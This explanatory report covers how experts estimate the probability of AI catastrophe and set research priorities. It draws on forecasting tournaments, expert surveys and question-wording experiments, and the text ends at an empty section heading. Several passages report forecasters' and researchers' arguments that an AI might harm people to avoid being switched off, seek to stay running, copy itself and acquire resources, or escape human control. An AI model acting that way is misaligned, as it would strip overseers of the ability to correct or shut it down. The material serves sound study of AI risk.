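# How experts weigh AI catastrophe risk against benefits when setting research priorities

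## What experts are asked to judge, and the ideas needed to follow it

Setting research priorities in artificial intelligence means deciding which problems should get money and people first. This is unusually awkward in AI because many of the people best placed to decide expect the technology to do great good but also think it might end in disaster. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. Researchers were asked to suppose that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad results for humanity.

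One exercise from 2022 has the problem in a simple form. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 forecasters estimated and argued over risks to humanity. Some were domain experts, people with knowledge of a particular subject. The others were superforecasters, mostly generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The organisers also asked them all how they would divide an additional $10,000 among efforts to avoid different existential risks, that is, threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. As Rose Hadshar recounts in a summary co-written with the institute, both groups gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. (A catastrophe, in the tournament, had to kill more than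 10% of humanity within five years.)

That combination isn't necessarily a mistake, because going from a forecast to a decision about money takes a good deal of judgement.

### From a forecast to a ranking

To divide the $10,000, the forecaster has to judge how probable each harm is, how large the harm and any accompanying benefit would be, how much a loss should count against a gain, and how to rank what to fund based on the weighed outcomes. Two people who split the money differently may disagree at any of these four steps, and we can't tell which from the split alone.

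Probability estimates get most of the attention, but they are hard to interpret without a date and often a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP's experts gave a median estimate in May and June 2026 of a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid.

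Size is harder to pin down, since researchers use very different thresholds for a catastrophe. The XPT's threshold, ten per cent of humanity, is roughly 800 million people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks, set its threshold at more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. Percentages from the two studies therefore refer to different events. The 2026 study also counted harms that cannot be tallied, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. It concedes that its scale may be uneven, since a lasting authoritarian takeover might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. The $10,000 question leaves out the size of the benefits because it concerns only avoiding risk.

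Some survey questions combine the probability of a harm with its size. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserve. They note that a scenario may worry people because it would be disastrous or because it is likely, and the answers don't distinguish between the two. Asking about general concern can also produce a different ranking from asking about severity. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns and twentieth by severity. Part of that gap may come from the design, since the experts rated severity only for risks they knew well but picked their top three concerns from the whole list.

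Two researchers who agree on the probability and size of every outcome can still disagree about whether a possible loss should count for more than an equal gain. This disagreement matters in practice because mixed forecasts are common. In the 2023 survey, nearly half of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction, so we can't infer from their optimism how much risk they would accept.

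The final ranking depends on what other people are already doing. Economists use the term marginal allocation for deciding how best to use the next dollar or researcher, given current spending. If nuclear risk already has plenty of funding and AI risk has little, the next $10,000 may do more good on AI even if nuclear war is the likelier disaster. Hadshar offers this as a possible explanation of the XPT answers. The organisers had also asked forecasters to divide the time of 100 new researchers, another marginal question, and to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody yet spends anything on avoiding catastrophes. Superforecasters surveyed after the tournament put nuclear risk first when dividing the $50 billion.

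Research priorities also depend on whether money can reduce the risk at all. In the estimates that Saeri and colleagues collected, the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from competition between AI developers was about 17% if organisations and governments carry on as they are, and 7% if they take practical, cost-effective precautions. For environmental harm, the chance with precautions was still 12%. A funder who wants the largest achievable reduction might therefore start with competition, while one who wants to address the most likely remaining catastrophe would not. However, the experts did not say how much each reduction would cost, and risks that start higher can fall further.

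### One coin toss

People often mix up the terms for weighing losses against gains. A coin toss can show the differences between them. The player wins $150 on heads and loses $100 on tails.

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A gamble with equal chances of winning $150 and losing $100 has an expected value of 0.5 × $150 − 0.5 × $100 = $25. A player who decides by expected value alone would take this bet, even at a thousand times the stakes.

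Suppose the organiser gives the player $100 and then offers the toss. A player who refuses keeps the $100, while one who accepts ends up with either $250 or nothing, an average of $125.

Risk aversion means preferring a sure outcome to a gamble with the same expected value. A risk-averse player would rather have $125 for certain than the toss, and a strongly risk-averse one would settle for the $100. This preference can arise just because each additional dollar is worth a little less than the one before, even if the player has no special dislike of losing. If the worth of a sum grows with its square root, for example, then $100 is worth 10 units and an even chance of $250 or nothing is worth 0.5 × 15.8, or 7.9, so the player keeps the $100.

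Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. It requires a reference point, the state of affairs from which a person counts an outcome as a gain or a loss. Take a player who values every dollar equally but counts each lost dollar double. With the $100 already in hand, the player measures from there, and the toss comes to 0.5 × 150 − 2 × 0.5 × 100 = −25. This player refuses as well, for a different reason. (The factor of two is only an illustration. In prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model of such choices, it is a quantity for experiments to estimate.)

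The organiser can tell the two players apart by describing the same final sums differently. This time there is no gift at the start, and the player chooses between $100 for certain and a toss that pays $250 or nothing. The player now measures from zero, so no outcome counts as a loss. The player who doubles losses compares $100 with the toss's average payout of $125 and takes the toss, while the square-root player still refuses. The change from refusing to accepting is a framing effect, which is a change in judgement that comes from describing or asking about the same thing in a different way.

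Loss aversion produced the framing effect here, but other framing effects involve no losses. When Grace and colleagues asked how likely machines were to outperform people at every task by certain dates, the answers implied a wait twice as long as when they asked for the date itself.

Choices about AI are much harder to interpret than the coin toss because experts can make the same choice for different reasons. Consider an expert who opposes a project with a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 95% chance of success. The expert may believe that extinction would be more than 19 times as bad as success would be good, in which case expected value alone is enough to reject the project (0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1). Or the expert may be risk-averse or loss-averse. The reference point is also unclear. A cure that AI never delivers is a missed gain relative to today's world, but it is a loss to someone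 who already counts on it, and a loss-averse person will mind the loss more.

### Three questions that share a name

The phrase "research priority" covers at least three questions, so experts' answers can seem inconsistent when they are answering different questions.

The $10,000 task and the ranking by Saeri and colleagues are both about which risk to study first. The *Expert Survey* (2025) covers the same kind of question in a narrower field, with 53 specialists assessing areas of research on AI reliability and security. People can answer this kind of question without any view on whether AI is good for the world.

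One question for experts is how the field as a whole should balance safety research against research that makes AI more capable. Grace and colleagues defined safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities, and 70% of their respondents wanted society to prioritise it more. The figure had been 47% in 2016, and *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) put it at 68%, though the definitions differed. Respondents did not have to say what should shrink to make room, so "more" was an easy answer. The same population was less enthusiastic when asked a more specific question. After a summary of the alignment problem (the worry that an advanced AI system will do exactly what people ask for and not what they want), 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but respondents did not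 generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

Experts are also asked whether a line of research should go ahead at all. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI specialists when humanity should build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, with answers ranging from "never" to "as fast as possible". Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. The 2023 respondents were also split over pace, although a large majority of them wanted more safety research. Of these respondents, 35% would have felt most optimistic about humanity's future with slower progress, 38% with faster progress and 27% with the current speed. Benefits matter as much as risks in this decision, because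 not building something also gives up any good it would have done.

### Who counts as an expert

No profession has AI catastrophe as its settled subject, so the organisers of surveys draw on several groups, and their choice affects the answers.

AI researchers know the technology first-hand. Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published at six leading venues, and 15% replied. They caution that these respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) raise the possibility that people who find AI less alarming may be more likely to work in it.

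Among AI safety specialists, selection probably works in the opposite direction, since worry about the technology is a common reason to go into safety research. Field asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement with the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. However, the safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample and came mostly from a single fellowship. The least worried respondents also knew the fewest concepts from safety research. Field interprets this as a sign that unfamiliarity adds to scepticism, but worried people may read more about what worries them.

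Economists bring knowledge of how technologies spread and affect growth and jobs. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) included 68 economists among its 339 experts, and the rest were computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists. The groups' answers differed little in LEAP's first three rounds, which dealt mainly with AI's progress and adoption rather than catastrophe.

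Superforecasters earn the title by forecasting accurately. Most of those in LEAP had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Their record comes mainly from short-range questions about politics and economics, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. They also did not beat the domain experts overall on the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Their reputation is therefore a weak reason to prefer their view of AI.

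Who chooses to respond can also skew a survey. Of the people Murphy and colleagues set out to represent, 14% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 28% of respondents. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, and concern about AI risk is widespread within it. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees and 8% of respondents. Reweighting the answers to correct for these shifts barely changed the results. This is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting can correct only for measured traits. Respondents may also have favoured their own research areas. The *Expert Survey* was anonymous, so its organisers could not check for this.

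Samples of people labelled "experts" can have very different outlooks. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33% of AI practitioners took a favourable view of the technology's long-term impact, compared with 56% of the experts in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey. Self-selected audiences can differ even more. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares polled people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Attendees were asked before the talk to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was about 50%. AI researchers gave a median of 5% in 2023 to a similar question that did not include this assumption.

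The Forecasting Research Institute found the widest gap in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a study of 22 people it chose because they disagreed. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. These numbers show how far apart informed people can be, but they don't indicate what a typical domain expert or superforecaster believes.

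## How likely experts think an AI catastrophe is

Expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe depend heavily on how fast the technology improves over the next few years. In LEAP's ninth survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. With slow progress, the median estimates for earlier dates were 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050. With rapid progress, they were 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050.

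In the slow scenario, AI is little more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, gives examples of rapid progress by 2030: AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer, and develops new cures for cancer on its own.

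The 2% and 10% figures each assume that one of the scenarios comes true, so neither is an overall estimate. According to the announcement, the average expert gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%, which leaves about half for something in between. A commenter disputed this summary of the results. If the risk in the in-between case also lies between 2% and 10%, weighting the scenarios by their probabilities gives an overall risk by 2100 of roughly 4% to 8%. This estimate is crude because it mixes medians with averages and combines answers from different surveys, but it is probably closer to the panel's view than either 2% or 10%.

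Deliberately slowing AI down might reduce the risk by much less than the fivefold gap between these forecasts suggests. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, which suggests that speed itself adds to the risk. But a gap between two conditional forecasts is not always a causal effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates in a pandemic. A forecaster may expect more deaths in a world with a mandate than in one without, and still believe that masks save lives, because governments are more likely to order masks when the outbreak is already bad. Similarly, an expert might associate rapid AI progress with reckless competition between developers, which could be dangerous even if progress were slower.

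The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe of the same scale from any cause. With rapid progress, the median estimate was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it's hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Those who gave it a smaller share thought the other main dangers were substantial on their own.

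The estimates are far higher for smaller disasters. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters put it at 70%, so they don't seem to dismiss AI harm in general, and the general public put it at 35%. The panel's disagreement about larger events was partly over whether a smaller disaster would come first and prompt governments to impose protective rules. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study by Saeri and colleagues, also reports at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years for 18 of 24 AI risks, though the study sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe.

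### The 2022 tournament

The XPT is the best-known earlier source of such forecasts. It ended on October 31, 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its forecasts were made before most of the public had used a chatbot of this kind. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but most of the experts specialised in other risks, and only about 30 AI experts answered the questions about AI. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, then revised them and their written reasons in discussion with a team.

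Hadshar gives these medians:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI, domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The domain experts' estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but less than six times for 2100. For extinction, the ratio fell from 200 to about eight. The two groups therefore seem to disagree partly about when the danger arrives.

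A survey after the tournament supports this interpretation. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (roughly, cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour) arrives by 2070. Among those who responded, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the domain experts' from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, so the domain experts' estimate was still a little over twice the superforecasters'.

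Many of the arguments in the teams' written summaries concern whether AI could kill on such a scale at all. Doubters argued that the logistics would be extremely difficult, that people would defend themselves, and that millions live in remote places where an AI would have little reason to go after them. Others replied that AI could use many means, including engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. The teams also disagreed about motive. Some thought AI systems would have no ill intent, while others thought a system might harm people without any, by acting against them to avoid being switched off or by using up resources they need to survive.

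The participants also disagreed about how people would respond. Optimists expected regulation to work and thought nobody would hand critical systems to an AI, because the risk would be obvious. Pessimists expected people to hand them over anyway for efficiency. This disagreement is as much about institutions as about technology, and knowing how neural networks work helps only a little in settling it.

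### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to collect a prize for predicting it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that most of the money in the XPT was for other things, such as persuasive arguments and correct forecasts of smaller events that might come before a disaster.

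For questions about years after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer. Participants scored higher the closer their predictions came to those groups' actual answers.

This can turn into a reward for guessing the popular opinion. Karger and colleagues use three imaginary forecasters to explain why it might still encourage careful work. Anna, Bob and Charlie have to predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. Each could answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers wins if everyone chooses it, so all three could lazily settle on 0.

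Now suppose Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling. They can win only by matching her, so they have to do the modelling too. This works if they believe careful work will lead everyone to the same answer.

Karger and colleagues propose dividing forecasters with good track records into two independent teams and asking each person to predict the other team's median. The prize shrinks with the square of the error. If the other team's median is 4%, a prediction of 7% earns a ninth as much as a prediction of 5%, because it is three times as far off. They tested this method, called reciprocal scoring, on questions whose answers would become known. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on the actual outcomes, and both groups did better than people with no incentive to be accurate.

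It's doubtful how far this result carries over to AI catastrophe. The argument assumes that careful people expect agreement, but many careful people disagree about AI. A forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't also has a reason to leave it out. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will find most facts. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. But a large team that finds the same facts won't necessarily share a forecaster's judgement about how machines more capable than people would behave.

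In the XPT, people with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of domain experts gave a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.24% for extinction, compared with 12% and 3% for domain experts as a whole. This is only weak evidence for the lower numbers, because the top fifth was just five people. Superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting one another's answers, but they were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say.

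Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also report that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about the long run. The researchers think these participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and were unlikely to get embarrassing feedback on such distant questions. This is possible, but participants could misjudge other people's opinions and still be right about AI.

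### Why the concerned and the sceptics disagree

After the tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not properly understood the case for AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics worked together to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. For the concerned group, the organisers sought people they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

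An existential catastrophe here meant human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million, or its annual economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. This is much more severe than the death of a tenth of humanity.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, debated online and held regular video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. By the end they could do this well, yet the sceptics' median estimate rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but the debate may not have caused much of that drop. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously.

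The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. A good crux has a reasonable chance of going either way and a large effect on the forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance that some warning sign will appear by 2030. If the sign appears, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.37%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%. At least half the participants in each group had a question that was roughly this informative or more so. But a sceptic who saw the warning sign would still be far below the concerned group's 20%.

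One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement between the sceptical and concerned groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, because they wanted real demonstrations and did not trust theoretical arguments. Several more years without one would reassure the concerned group. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

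That is a reduction of about 5%, which suggests that the next few years may not settle the argument. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a much better question may not exist, because if one answer could bring the two sides together, they would probably disagree less already. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics were more interested in lethal technologies and in evidence of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. AI's near-term effects on the economy, though often debated, made little difference to either group.

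The two groups' forecasts were closer over longer periods. Both thought AI will very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI will cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable. However, the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

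The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would make a sudden end to humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the fate of other species, many of which died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on arguments with several theoretical steps. A reader of the institute's summary suggested that this group had little choice, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it would happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. This seems right, but it doesn't make arguments with many steps more reliable.

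The high bar for an existential catastrophe explains only part of the disagreement. When the organisers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%. Several sceptics considered even 1% alarming, and one argued that governments should respond to a 1% chance of such an event the same way as to a 25% chance. The dispute over probability may matter less than it seems to someone deciding whether AI risk deserves any attention. It matters more to a funder with a fixed budget, because a 25% risk could justify taking money from other causes when a 1% risk would not.

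### Familiarity and selection

Experts may also disagree because some are unfamiliar with safety research, which Field suggests is a cause of scepticism. Only 21% of Field's respondents said they knew the idea of "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. This is the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Respondents who were more familiar with the idea tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23. Differences in familiarity therefore account for roughly 5% of the variation in the answers (the square of the correlation).

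Familiarity with particular ideas was associated with larger differences of opinion on some practical points. Among respondents who knew about "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Field describes a broader split between people who see AI as a tool under human control and those who see it as an agent that may escape control.

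Unfamiliarity may explain why some researchers have never considered the question of existential risk, but it doesn't explain why well-informed people remain sceptical. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, teaching people about the subject should make them more worried. Field gave each respondent one of four short passages to read, one of which was an ordinary news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to show that the reading had an effect. A short passage is a weak test. The adversarial collaboration was a much stronger one, and its sceptics barely changed their views after taking part for a median of 80 hours.

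Conversely, the expert groups may contain too many people who were already worried, and there is good evidence of this in the XPT. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11%. These shares are for experts on all the risks, but they make it hard to treat 12% as the view of AI researchers in general. Field's survey could have the same problem on a smaller scale, since only about 10% of the people invited took part, and those interested in safety may have been keener to answer.

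LEAP recruited more broadly, and the rough overall figure of 4% to 8% falls between the estimates of the XPT's superforecasters and its domain experts. The much larger 2023 survey found a median of 5% for extinction or a comparable disaster, which suggests that this level of worry isn't confined to a fringe. So selection probably raised the XPT experts' estimate without fully explaining it. Selection also doesn't show who is right, because people may join a movement concerned about AI after concluding that the danger is real. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on short-range questions and beliefs about existential risk, so that accuracy hasn't settled the matter either.

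### What a median can hide

Nearly all of these headline figures are medians, the middle answer when answers are ranked by size. Medians are popular because one extreme answer barely changes them, but forecasts of AI risk differ so widely that the median can be a poor summary. At the start of the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' estimates ranged from 0.0000001% to 3%, a 30-million-fold difference. At the end, their mean was 0.46%, nearly four times their median of 0.12%, because the mean depends mostly on the few largest answers.

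The gap between the median and the mean is even greater if we combine the two groups. The median of all 22 final forecasts is 2.2%, while the mean is about 12%. The sceptics' forecasts ran up to 2% and the concerned group's started at 2.4%, so the median falls between the groups and matches nobody's forecast. It would have fallen within the sceptics' range if the organisers had invited a few more of them.

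A funder who wants to calculate an expected value and thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right should use the mean. Using the median of 2.2% would understate the expected loss by a factor of more than five. However, the mean gives a few people great influence. The highest estimate in the concerned group was 55%, which adds as much to the total as about 450 sceptics at 0.12%. If that one person was careless, the mean is badly wrong. It makes sense to consider the mean, the median and the full range of answers before setting a budget.

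An average of experts' answers doesn't show how much evidence is behind each one. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. Suppose you know that one of its six sides has a star and two don't, but the other three are unknown. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. CSET proposes giving decision-makers both the lower number ("belief") and the higher one ("plausibility"), because most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance rather than chance. An expert who has ruled out most routes to catastrophe and one who has no idea which routes are open might both answer 2%, but the second has much more to learn from research.

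## How the wording of a question changes the answer

A percentage from an expert survey depends partly on how the organisers asked for it. The XPT's organisers learned how large this effect can be when they put the tournament's extinction questions to the public.

### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates recruited online. They answered in percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between those of the tournament's superforecasters and experts.

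The researchers then asked the same group a different version of the question. They first showed respondents ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then gave the chance that humanity goes extinct by 2100 as "1 in X", filling in X themselves. The new medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

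The estimated chance of extinction from AI had fallen from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, the expected deaths fell from 160 million to fewer than 300. A funder might put AI ahead of almost everything else or ignore it, depending on which estimate they believed.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, thinks people often can't tell a 2% chance from one in 300,000. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Khan told a journalist that she had to be an optimist about AI, and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

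The experiment changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so it can't show which change caused the drop. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* argued about this in the comments. One thought the format mattered most, because people usually see odds used for very rare events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages used for open contests, such as elections. To this reader, a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low and a 1-in-1,000 chance sounds high, although they are the same.

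Psychologists have found that people tend to perceive a "1 in 200" risk as higher than the same risk expressed as a percentage, as Dickson, Espa and colleagues (2024) explain in *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates*. Someone with a fixed sense of how likely extinction is would then choose a smaller probability when answering in odds than in percentages.

Another reader suspected that the examples, a list full of tiny probabilities, might pull answers down through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. This reader proposed an experiment to separate the two explanations. One group would see very rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another would see odds for fairly common events, such as the 1-in-100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident.

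In a similar later test, the institute removed the rarest examples from the list. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several respondents then gave the lowest probability still on it. They may have meant only that extinction is as unlikely as anything they could think of, in which case their answers reflect the list more than their beliefs. But the format probably matters too. In three other experiments, people estimated the likelihood of rare hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The scale strongly affected their estimates, and seeing comparison risks did not weaken the effect.

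The tiny numbers fit badly with people's other answers. The college graduates also predicted when humanity will die out, and their median answer was the year 2500. If extinction has an even chance of happening by then and the yearly risk is constant, the chance by 2100 is about 11%, much closer to 5% than to 1 in 15 million. A separate survey of 395 Americans, *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, found medians of 5% for extinction within 100 years and 20% within 500. These answers are roughly consistent, since a constant 5% risk per century gives about 23% over five centuries. The comparisons suggest that the tiny numbers were not what people had believed all along, though they don't show that 5% is accurate.

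It is unknown whether experts would show the same drop. The institute had not tried the experiment on them by September 2024, when Karger gave the interview. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader who blamed the format replied that a smaller effect could still be huge. If the domain experts' estimates fell by a factor of only 10,000, their 3% estimate for extinction from AI would become about 1 in 330,000.

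Superforecasters do use very small percentages when they think them appropriate. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. However, the college graduates' median for 2030 was also small, at 0.001%, and their estimates for 2100 still fell sharply when the question changed.

### Three versions of the extinction question

Grace and colleagues built tests of wording into their 2023 survey. For several topics, they wrote more than one version of a question and let chance decide who saw which. The resulting groups should be alike on average, so a clear difference between their answers probably comes from the wording. The organisers ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still listed those results as "coming soon" in June 2026. (AI Impacts is the research group behind the survey.)

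Each researcher saw one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a deadline.

| Cause and deadline in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
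| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The question about losing control got the highest answers, although it seems to describe a narrower event. Losing control of an AI system is only one way AI advances could cause human extinction. There are others, such as someone deliberately using AI to design a plague. Extinction through loss of control therefore can't be more likely than extinction through AI advances in general.

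The difference between the answers to the two wordings is unlikely to be due to chance. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, and a gap that large would turn up less than 1% of the time if the wording made no difference. The medians in the 2022 survey were also 5% and 10%. But the doubling of the median probably exaggerates the effect. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

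Some respondents may also have understood the question differently. The probability of a loss of control causing extinction could mean the chance that both happen, or the chance that extinction follows if control is lost. The second could easily be higher, so researchers who read the question differently could give different answers without disagreeing about the risk.

The 100-year deadline made little difference. Respondents may have ignored it, or they may expect any such disaster to come within a century.

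A fourth question asked all the respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and to divide 100% among possible outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the extremely bad outcome was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, well below the means for the other three questions. This is surprising, because the assumption should make extinction more likely. One possible reason is that people dividing up 100% have to leave some of it for the good outcomes, while a question about extinction alone doesn't require this.

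Wording had a larger effect on forecasts of when AI will reach this level. Half the researchers estimated the probability that AI would reach it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. According to Grace and colleagues, the first group's forecasts reached a 50% chance after 34 years and the second group's after 17. Asking about fixed periods had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. The organisers don't know which version of the question is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

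Two descriptions of the goal produced an even wider gap. Researchers expected a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't expect the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. The dates should be close, since jobs consist of tasks. But the researchers asked about occupations had first considered four particular jobs and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking in detail about a specific job, such as a surgeon's, may make full automation seem further away.

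### Vivid causes and familiar numbers

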